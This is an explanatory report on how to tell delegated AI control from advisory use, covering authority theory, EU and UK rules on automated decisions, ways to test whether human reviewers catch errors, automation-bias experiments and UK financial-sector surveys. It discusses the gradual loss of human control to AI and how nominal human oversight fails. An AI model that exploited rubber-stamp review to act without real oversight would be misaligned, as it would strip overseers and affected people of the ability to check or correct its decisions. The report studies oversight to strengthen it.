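# What AI systems already control, and how to document it

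## What does it mean for an AI system to control something?

AI systems now block card payments, approve loans, take down posts, steer cars and run commands on other computers. In some of these jobs the software acts by itself, while in others it produces a score or a suggestion and a person decides what to do with it, or at least formally approves it. A survey that asks companies whether they "use AI" will not distinguish between these cases.

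Counting what AI systems control requires a narrower definition of control. A system has delegated control when its output determines what happens, either because no person makes the decision or because the person who signs off on the output does not change it in practice. Its use is advisory when it informs a person who makes the decision and departs from the output when there is reason to.

### Resources and decision processes

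A resource is something a system can spend, move or operate, such as money, electricity, vehicles, computers or user accounts. A decision process is a choice that an organisation makes repeatedly, such as who gets a loan or which posts a platform removes. An AI system often controls one without the other. A credit model can decide every loan application at a bank without being able to move money, because a clerk or another program pays out the loans. An AI agent (a system that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal) may hold the password to a company's servers without having made any significant decisions yet. A list that covers only resources or only decisions will therefore miss one of these systems.

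*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that cognitive ability by itself gives a system no economic or institutional power, but that even a system that only produces text can have influence when people rely on its recommendations.

The size of a resource is an amount, such as a number of pounds or megawatts, while the size of a decision process is the number of decisions and the stakes of each. Surveys and inventories usually count use cases (single applications of AI) instead, and one use case may involve ten decisions a year or ten million.

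### Which programs count as AI

Most official counts start from the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Such a system is machine-based and has an explicit or implicit objective. It infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The definition allows any level of autonomy, so it covers systems that only give advice as well as those that act.

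The important word is "infers". Rule-based automation does something simpler. It applies fixed rules that people wrote, and nothing in it comes from data.

Suppose a bank stops 1,000 payments a day. A fixed rule that holds any transfer above £5,000 to a payee the customer added within the past day stops 900 of them, and a model that learned from past fraud cases stops the other 100. If the bank retires the rule and gives the whole job to the model, AI's share rises from 10% to 100%, but no person has given up any control, because machines were already stopping all of these payments. A count that leaves out rule-based automation would show a tenfold rise in AI control without showing that the model took over from a rule rather than from people.

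Systems that combine a model with fixed rules are harder to classify. Suppose a model scores each payment and a fixed rule stops any that score above 0.9. People chose the threshold, but the score determines whether a particular payment is stopped, so it makes sense to count this system as AI. The OECD also lists "knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that the term typically covers. These include programs that reason over facts and rules typed in by experts. An old expert system of this kind is AI under the OECD's broad reading, but rule-based automation under a stricter one that requires learning from data. Two organizations can therefore both keep careful registers and still classify the same program differently, so readers comparing the registers have to check which reading each one uses.

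### Formal and real authority

Economists faced a version of this problem before it arose with AI. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They note that shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

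In their model a boss holds the right to decide and a subordinate looks for projects and recommends one. The boss learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs more and more steeply. The subordinate learns it with probability e. A boss who is informed picks her own favourite, worth B to her. A boss who is not informed approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, and on average this is worth αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

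EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

In this model, it is rational for an uninformed boss to approve the subordinate's proposal, because choosing for herself would risk picking something worse. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, and when it does, the subordinate has real authority but no formal authority.

The formula also gives the value of checking, which is B(1 − αe) to the boss per unit of E, before subtracting the effort it takes. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55B if the subordinate is informed half the time and about 0.15B if the subordinate is informed 95% of the time. So a sensible boss checks less as her subordinate gets better. The same arithmetic applies to a person reviewing alerts from an accurate fraud model, who has reason to check less even if she isn't lazy.

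Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both reduce a boss's scrutiny. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide quickly makes only a cursory investigation. They also described a boss who can overrule subordinates but lets minor matters go so as not to discourage initiative, and they distinguished this from rubber-stamping. The two look alike from outside because both leave a record of unchanged approvals, so lawyers and researchers have had to develop tests of whether human review is real.

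The comparison with AI is imperfect because the subordinate has private interests, such as perks or a career, and a fraud model has none. The fraud model's output can still drift from what the bank needs because of the objective and data its builders chose. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that a language model bought for decision support can acquire real authority by proposing the menu of options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor fixed the range of recommendations in training, so the company is delegating to a system whose boundaries somebody else governs, which Park calls "stacked delegation".

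Some experimental evidence supports the part about vendors. Park put two-option business scenarios to Meta's Llama model before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to its vendor's chosen values. After alignment, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. This is evidence about the recommendations managers receive, but the experiment did not examine how often managers follow them.

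### From ten levels to four modes

Engineers approached the subject by starting with the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles remotely and included a ten-step scale from full human control to full automation. The scale spread far beyond undersea vehicles. In 2000, Sheridan remarked with some concern that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

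One problem with the scale is that it gives a whole system a single number. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A bank's software may gather and analyse payment data without human involvement, while an analyst makes and carries out every decision.

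Selection and execution matter most for recording who controls what. Most record-keepers could not apply ten levels consistently, and four modes are enough: the system advises, acts after approval, acts unless vetoed, or acts alone within limits people have set. The table matches the ten levels, in the wording that later papers usually reprint, to the four modes.

| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
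|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advises |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advises |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advises |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Acts after approval |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acts unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acts alone |
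| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Acts alone |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines | Acts alone |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Acts alone, without limits |

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people are told afterwards. This matters a good deal for record-keeping but doesn't change who made the decision. Level 10, taken literally, sets no limits on the system, and is mainly useful as the end point of the scale.

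A suspicious bank transfer shows how the modes differ. A customer tries to send £8,400 to a payee added to the account ten minutes earlier. A fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.93.

If the system advises, the score appears on an analyst's screen next to the customer's history. The analyst may call the customer, then holds or releases the payment.

If the system acts after approval, it prepares a hold, which takes effect when the analyst presses a button.

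If the system acts unless vetoed, it announces that it will hold the payment in five minutes, and the analyst can cancel.

If the system acts alone, it holds the payment at once. Under limits the bank's managers set beforehand, it may hold payments of up to £50,000 for no more than 24 hours, and may not close an account. An analyst may look at a sample of the holds the following week.

The model, the score and the payment are the same in all four cases, and a register could accurately list any of them as "machine learning for fraud detection". The main difference is that if the analyst has already gone home, the system's choice takes effect only in the last two modes.

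One system can also run in several modes at the same time. The bank might let the model stop payments scoring above 0.95 on its own, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to an analyst for approval, and let everything below 0.6 through. Letting a payment through is also a decision, and the model makes it alone, probably for the great majority of payments. The bank could therefore truthfully report that "a person approves every hold" even if people see very few of the decisions.

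The mode describes the formal arrangement, but real authority may lie elsewhere. An analyst who receives 400 proposed holds in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who get verification requests too often may approve them by rule of thumb, without proper checks. If the analyst does this, the AI system has delegated control in practice, even though the process is formally in approval mode.

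### Why people want a record

The most obvious reason is accountability. When a bank wrongly freezes someone's wages, that person needs to know who or what made the decision and who can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how this can go wrong when an organisation puts a human into the decision chain who has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there to absorb the liability. It calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research.

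Correlated failure is another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may stop being isolated. Ten banks that buy the same fraud model may well freeze the accounts of the same sort of customer on the same morning, whereas ten separate teams of analysts will make different mistakes. Nobody could foresee the shared failure from a list that leaves out the vendor.

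*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most far-reaching reason. It argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human labour and thought to run. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition drives the change, because firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up. The loss of influence then spreads, because companies can use economic power to shape regulation and public opinion. Handovers to AI could add up to an irreversible loss of human influence even if each one is small and no AI system seeks power.

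The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. It acknowledges that most economic activity still follows decisions by individual humans, with only a small amount passed to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics. It calls for the missing measurements, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

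Critics reply that delegation is ordinary management. According to the essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, whether it is wise to hand work to an AI agent depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable, just as it does with employees and outside contractors. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, and that the existential worry begins only where those ways are permanently lost. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the scenario's feedback loops reinforce the drift, and that it leaves out the conflict and organised resistance that could slow or redirect it.

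Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that limits on AI cost money, so firms have a reason to get round them, and that firms stop training people to do a task they expect to automate. The remaining disagreement is whether people can still revoke a delegation in practice when they can revoke it on paper. The invented bank can switch its fraud model off at any time, but after five years it may have no analysts who know how to review payments by hand, and several times as many payments to review. Its right to take the job back would then be formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and the ordinary-management reply would no longer apply. Finding out whether real organisations are in that position requires knowing who could do the work if the system stopped, as well as who is allowed to stop it.

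## How can delegated control be told apart from advice?

In Europe, people have special rights against decisions that no human makes. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide what counts as real human involvement.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless a contract with the person requires them, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

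The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can put a person at the end of the process and say that this person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit-scoring company.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

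Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To establish the significant effect, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The court concluded that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

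The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because lenders generally don't have the details of the scoring. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and the score had real authority, and the court attached the legal duties to the score.

The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". It covers a lender that refuses nearly all applicants with low scores, but it is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 70% of them. Agreement between scores and decisions also doesn't prove that the lender has delegated control, because a loan officer who reads every file carefully will still refuse most applicants with low scores if the scores are accurate.

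It can be hard to establish even whether a person took part in a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention when Uber's systems blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber said it would appeal, and told Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The events date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber and the regulator still disagree about whether a computer permanently removed some of the drivers. A record of who reviewed each deactivation, and when, would probably have settled this.

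### The British test

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations that decide whether particular kinds of case meet the test.

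The Act also replaced most of the ban with safeguards. A company may now let software make most significant decisions about people if it tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If a system acts unless an analyst vetoes it, and it freezes an account after the analyst has gone home, the analyst had an opportunity to intervene but no meaningful involvement. An intelligence service could probably say that this decision was not entirely automated, while a bank could not.

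Most of the detail comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, including a chapter called *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. According to the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
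- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Human review has to happen every time, before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

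In one of the draft's examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the decision. The ICO regards this as lacking meaningful human involvement. It does find meaningful involvement in another example, where a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. A bank that lets a fraud model freeze accounts and has an analyst look at a sample the following week would not meet this standard, because the review would come after the accounts were frozen and leave some cases unchecked.

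The draft treats simple rules differently. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and software rejects the rest, the ICO considers that a human made the decision. This fits the distinction between AI systems and rule-based automation, at least for simple rules.

None of this was final as of 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO (2026) had closed its consultation on 29 May, and in July its *Technology* page listed the guidance as being drafted, with publication due in winter 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice that courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

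The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which can include hiring software. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives 2 December 2027 as the date this requirement starts for one large group of them. The overseer must be able to understand an output and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. US federal agencies instead consider whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision.

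### What reviewers actually do

An organisation's description of its system is weak evidence that the system meets any of these tests. In a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO infers that solely automated decisions are uncommon because many systems keep some human involvement.

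The ICO's own work on hiring gives some reason to doubt this. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, but it shows that a company can sincerely misdescribe its own process.

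An organisation can collect more helpful information: how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they change the output, what they can see, what extra work or consequences they face if they disagree, and what happens if nobody responds.

A very short time per case can show that a review was not careful, though a long one does not prove that it was. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (2023) reported an extreme example for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to find claims where the procedure did not match the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

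Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and procedures, and that it pays most of the claims that go through the process automatically. It also said the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that the software only matches codes and does not use AI.

If Cigna is right about the software, PxDx is rule-based automation, and the case isn't evidence about the quality of AI decisions. It is still good evidence about sign-off, because nobody can weigh a medical recommendation in 1.2 seconds, whatever kind of program produced it. Cigna's other points are about how much harm the process did, though a patient who has already had the treatment may still have to pay for it. Those points don't show that the doctors reviewed the claims.

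More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence besides the system's output. An analyst who sees only a fraud score of 0.93 can agree with it or guess. If she can see the customer's history, and writes down her own view before the score appears, she has grounds for disagreeing.

Reviewers can also be penalised for disagreeing with an AI system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers need the authority to override the system and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. The penalty can be as small as extra work. If approving a case takes ten seconds and overriding it takes ten minutes of forms, one override takes as long as 60 approvals, which gives a reviewer with a daily quota a reason to approve.

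*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect.

When reviewers are busy or away, a system that acts unless vetoed decides every case that nobody reviews in time. A log that records both approvals and timeouts as "not overridden" doesn't show how often this happens.

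### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is easy to calculate from most logs, but a low rate does not by itself show that control has been delegated. A careful reviewer of an excellent system should agree with it nearly all the time. The ICO's 2019 advice, as Data Protection Report quoted it, was that monitoring should flag cases where reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs "and cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them. Such decisions may count as solely automated.

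The error-catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Here are two invented reviewers who look identical in an ordinary log:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Outputs changed | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 42 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Error-catch rate | 16% | 80% |

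Each reviewer also changed two correct outputs. If all these changes introduced errors, the total falls from 50 to 44 in Reviewer A's cases and from 10 to 4 in Reviewer B's.

Who makes the decision matters mainly when the system is wrong. In those cases, Reviewer A let the system's output stand 84% of the time and Reviewer B did so 20% of the time. A's system has delegated control over most of what she signs, while B's is close to advisory, but the override rate doesn't show this difference.

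The override rate can also change when a person's behaviour has not. Suppose A's employer buys a better model that makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 50. She still catches 16% of errors and wrongly changes two outputs in every 1,000. Her override rate falls from 1% to below 0.4%, and someone tracking it might wrongly conclude that she had stopped checking.

### Measuring the error-catch rate

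The error-catch rate is harder to measure, because an ordinary log does not show which of the 990 unchanged outputs were wrong. Planting errors is one way to measure it. Airports have done this for years, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A bank could similarly insert wrong fraud alerts into an analyst's queue.

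With 50 planted errors, Reviewer A would catch about 8 and Reviewer B about 40. Chance would move either result by roughly 10 percentage points up or down, which is small next to the gap between them. At 72 seconds a case, the test takes each reviewer an hour, and writing realistic errors takes longer. Somebody also has to make sure that the planted errors never take effect, because otherwise the test could freeze a real customer's wages.

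Tests with planted errors tend to overstate how well reviewers perform. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for targets in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding 50 errors to Reviewer B's thousand cases would raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to nearly 6%, so she would probably catch a larger share of them during the test than on an ordinary day.

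A blind second review avoids this problem by using real cases. A second person decides a random sample of those cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's answer, and somebody then compares the results. This takes many hours when errors are rare. To find 50 real errors among outputs like Reviewer B's, the bank would have to review about 5,000 cases again. If a careful review takes ten minutes, that is over 830 hours. For Reviewer A, whose system is wrong five times as often, it would be about 170 hours.

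Second reviewers make mistakes too, so the bank needs someone to settle the disagreements. In lending there may be no right answer to find, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank might reasonably plant a few errors every month and pay for a blind review once a year, partly to see how much the catch rate for planted errors overstates the rate for real ones.

### Experiments on automation bias

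In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Experimenters measure it much as an auditor would, by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with bad advice, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower in the second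 group.

Training is one of the ICO's five conditions, and in this trial it did not stop doctors from following bad advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

Experience seems to help people catch wrong suggestions, though even very experienced people often miss them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they classified 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

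When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers therefore did about as well as Reviewer A, and even the most experienced did much worse than Reviewer B. However, a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong on 30% of images, and readers may behave differently when a patient's health depends on them.

Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert in three Dutch experiments. Two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. People didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. This is evidence against a special trust in computers, but it doesn't make a nominal review any safer, because a reviewer who defers equally to software and to a colleague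 still lets the software's errors through.

The rate at which people catch errors varies so much with the task and the people involved that a figure from one setting cannot replace a measurement in another. The experiments give good reason not to assume a high rate where nobody has measured it.

### Can human review make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and others require that human input be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge how reliable a given output is, and when they override one, they often make the result worse.

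Green's second objection is about legitimacy. A promise of human review reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. The front-line official who signs becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the people who chose the system. Green would have agencies show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

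Weak review is arguably still better than none. Reviewer A catches only 8 of 50 errors, but that may let eight people keep their benefits. Dropping the requirement for a reviewer would not by itself make any agency test its systems better. A legal requirement for human involvement also gives regulators something to enforce, as the Uber fine shows.

I think this reply succeeds only if the agency would have used the system anyway.

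If the system would have been approved without the promise of review, the eight errors the reviewer caught are a pure gain. If that promise is what got the system approved, the 42 errors she missed are partly a result of it, and they should be compared with the errors officials would have made without the system. Green's survey covers what policies require, so it cannot show how many systems would have gone ahead without the promise.

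The new British rules give companies somewhat less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision. Under a general ban, a company could make a forbidden process lawful by adding a nominal reviewer. Now it can often automate the decision openly if it offers the safeguards. But the right to contest a decision protects only the people who use it, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

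Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping human reviewers, and an error-catch rate is the kind of evidence needed. The ICO's five criteria cover a reviewer's powers, training and attention to the data, but not whether she catches errors. Reviewer A could meet nearly all of them on paper.

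## Which decisions do banks, lenders and insurers leave to machines?

British regulators have surveyed financial firms about AI since 2019. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. The Bank runs the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and 105 of those firms completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents.

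According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms surveyed had deployed agents. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. The survey used four levels of autonomy, and the shares add up to 150% because one firm can have agents at several levels. The last column of the table below matches each level to the closest of the four modes of control.

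| Level of autonomy | Share of firms | Number of firms (approx.) | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | 80% | 84 | Advises |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Acts alone within limits |
| Needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | Acts after approval in some cases, alone in others |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 | Acts alone |

The 2% figure understates how many firms have delegated some control to AI agents. 46% of firms have agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and if nobody approves those actions one by one, the agents control them. The survey's levels mostly describe how much an agent is allowed to do, not who makes the decisions within those limits. But the 46% could include many firms whose agents take only trivial actions, since an agent that resets staff passwords would count the same as one that refunds customers.

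Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and coding. DIGIT reports that 16% used them for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers over the following year.

That 9% covers only agents. A credit model that only returns a probability isn't an agent, so a lender could let such a model decide every loan application and still truthfully answer that it has no agents approving customer outcomes.

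Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also notes that the results describe only the firms that took part. Participation was open to all firms, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged every firm to respond before the 31 July deadline. Firms with more AI to describe may have been more willing to fill in the long version. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the long version had any agents, the share with agents would be 43% of all respondents, compared with 80% of those that completed it.

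### What "24% of those" means

The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* is more useful for ordinary machine learning, because it reported on automated decision-making across all AI use cases. The 118 firms that responded, 50 of them UK banks, reported that 55% of their use cases had some degree of automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". A further 2% were fully autonomous, and another 2% involved "automation with dynamic models", which the report does not explain.

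The wording doesn't settle what the 24% is a share of, but all use cases seems somewhat more likely. The two 2% figures beside it are shares of all AI applications, and the 24% may belong to the same series. Read literally, though, "24% of those" means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. The 24% could also conceivably be the share of firms with at least one semi-autonomous system, because the chart's subtitle is "Percentage of firms with automated decision-making approaches", although its title is about use cases.

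The difference matters because the semi-autonomous category probably contains most of the delegated control. The report defines these systems as able to make a range of decisions on their own, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. A lending model that decides 95 of every 100 applications and passes the other five to staff would fit that description. Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems, which both decide at least some cases alone, together made up between 15% and 26% of use cases, depending on how one reads the 24%. The 2% figure covers only the fully autonomous systems, so it leaves out nearly all of these.

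The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, cites the same survey but says that 55% of use cases have some form of "autonomous" decision-making. The survey called this decision-making "automated" and used "autonomous" only for the narrower categories.

In both editions of the survey, the figure for the highest level of autonomy was 2%. The 2024 figure was a share of all use cases, while the 2026 figure was a share of firms with a certain kind of agent, so comparing them doesn't show whether autonomy has grown.

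### Use cases, decisions and money

Even if we knew in what share of use cases a machine decides alone, we would not know what share of decisions machines make. Suppose a bank has 50 use cases. One is a fraud model that decides alone on 10 million card payments a day, averaging £40 each. Another advises staff on ten corporate loans a day of £50 million each. The other 48 each advise on 1,000 routine matters a day that involve no money.

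Only 2% of this bank's use cases are fully autonomous, but they account for 99.5% of the decisions and £400 million (44%) of the £900 million at stake each day. A report that gave only the 2% would be accurate, but it would leave readers thinking that humans still control almost everything at the bank.

The survey partly remedies this with a question about materiality, in which firms rate the impact of each use case. They can consider amounts of money, numbers of customers, importance to business decisions and the effect on the firm's solvency. In 2024 they rated 62% of use cases as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. However, the report did not combine the ratings with the answers on autonomy, so readers cannot tell how many of the fully autonomous 2% were rated high.

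In 2024 the median respondent had nine AI use cases, but the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest users in the 2026 sample held 43% of all AI systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones. A percentage of systems therefore mostly reflects what a few big banks do and how finely they divide their software when they count it, but a percentage of firms gives a small building society the same weight as a bank with millions of customers.

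### Surveys outside Britain

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed financial firms and public authorities worldwide for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. The centre's executive director, Bryan Zhang, says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* that four in five firms are deploying AI at some level and that agents have "crossed into the mainstream". Agent use looks more modest in *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, which reports that over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had got past the pilot stage.

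The gap between this 21% and the British 80% may be partly due to the mix of countries, since Burges Salmon notes that firms with mature AI were most likely to be in advanced economies. The questions also differed. The Cambridge figure describes how far a firm has got with a technology, and a firm can be at an advanced stage with agents that only advise, or run a small pilot in which an agent moves money by itself.

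In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption, with gaps in their data and no common definitions. Until that changes, the best way to see whether a person or a machine makes a decision is to follow individual processes.

### Consumer credit

Lenders usually first check a personal loan application against fixed rules, which might exclude anyone under 18 or recently bankrupt. A model then uses the credit file, income and other details to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. Software compares this probability with a cut-off and approves the loan, refuses it or refers it to an underwriter.

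The lender's managers set the cut-off. In the simplest case it follows from what the lender stands to earn and lose. If a repaid loan earns G and a default costs L, the expected profit on a loan is

(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L). A lender that earns £600 on a repaid loan and loses £3,000 on a default breaks even when p is about 17%. It might approve everyone below 14%, refuse everyone above 20% and have staff look at those in between. Staff would probably also see applications with mismatched documents, unusually large loans and complaints from people who were refused.

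If a vendor's update to the model lowers every applicant's estimated probability of default by a fifth, the lender will approve more people even though no manager has changed the cut-off. In the 2026 survey, third-party systems made up 53% of those that British firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. The Financial Policy Committee warns that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misprice credit at once and cut some households or businesses off from loans.

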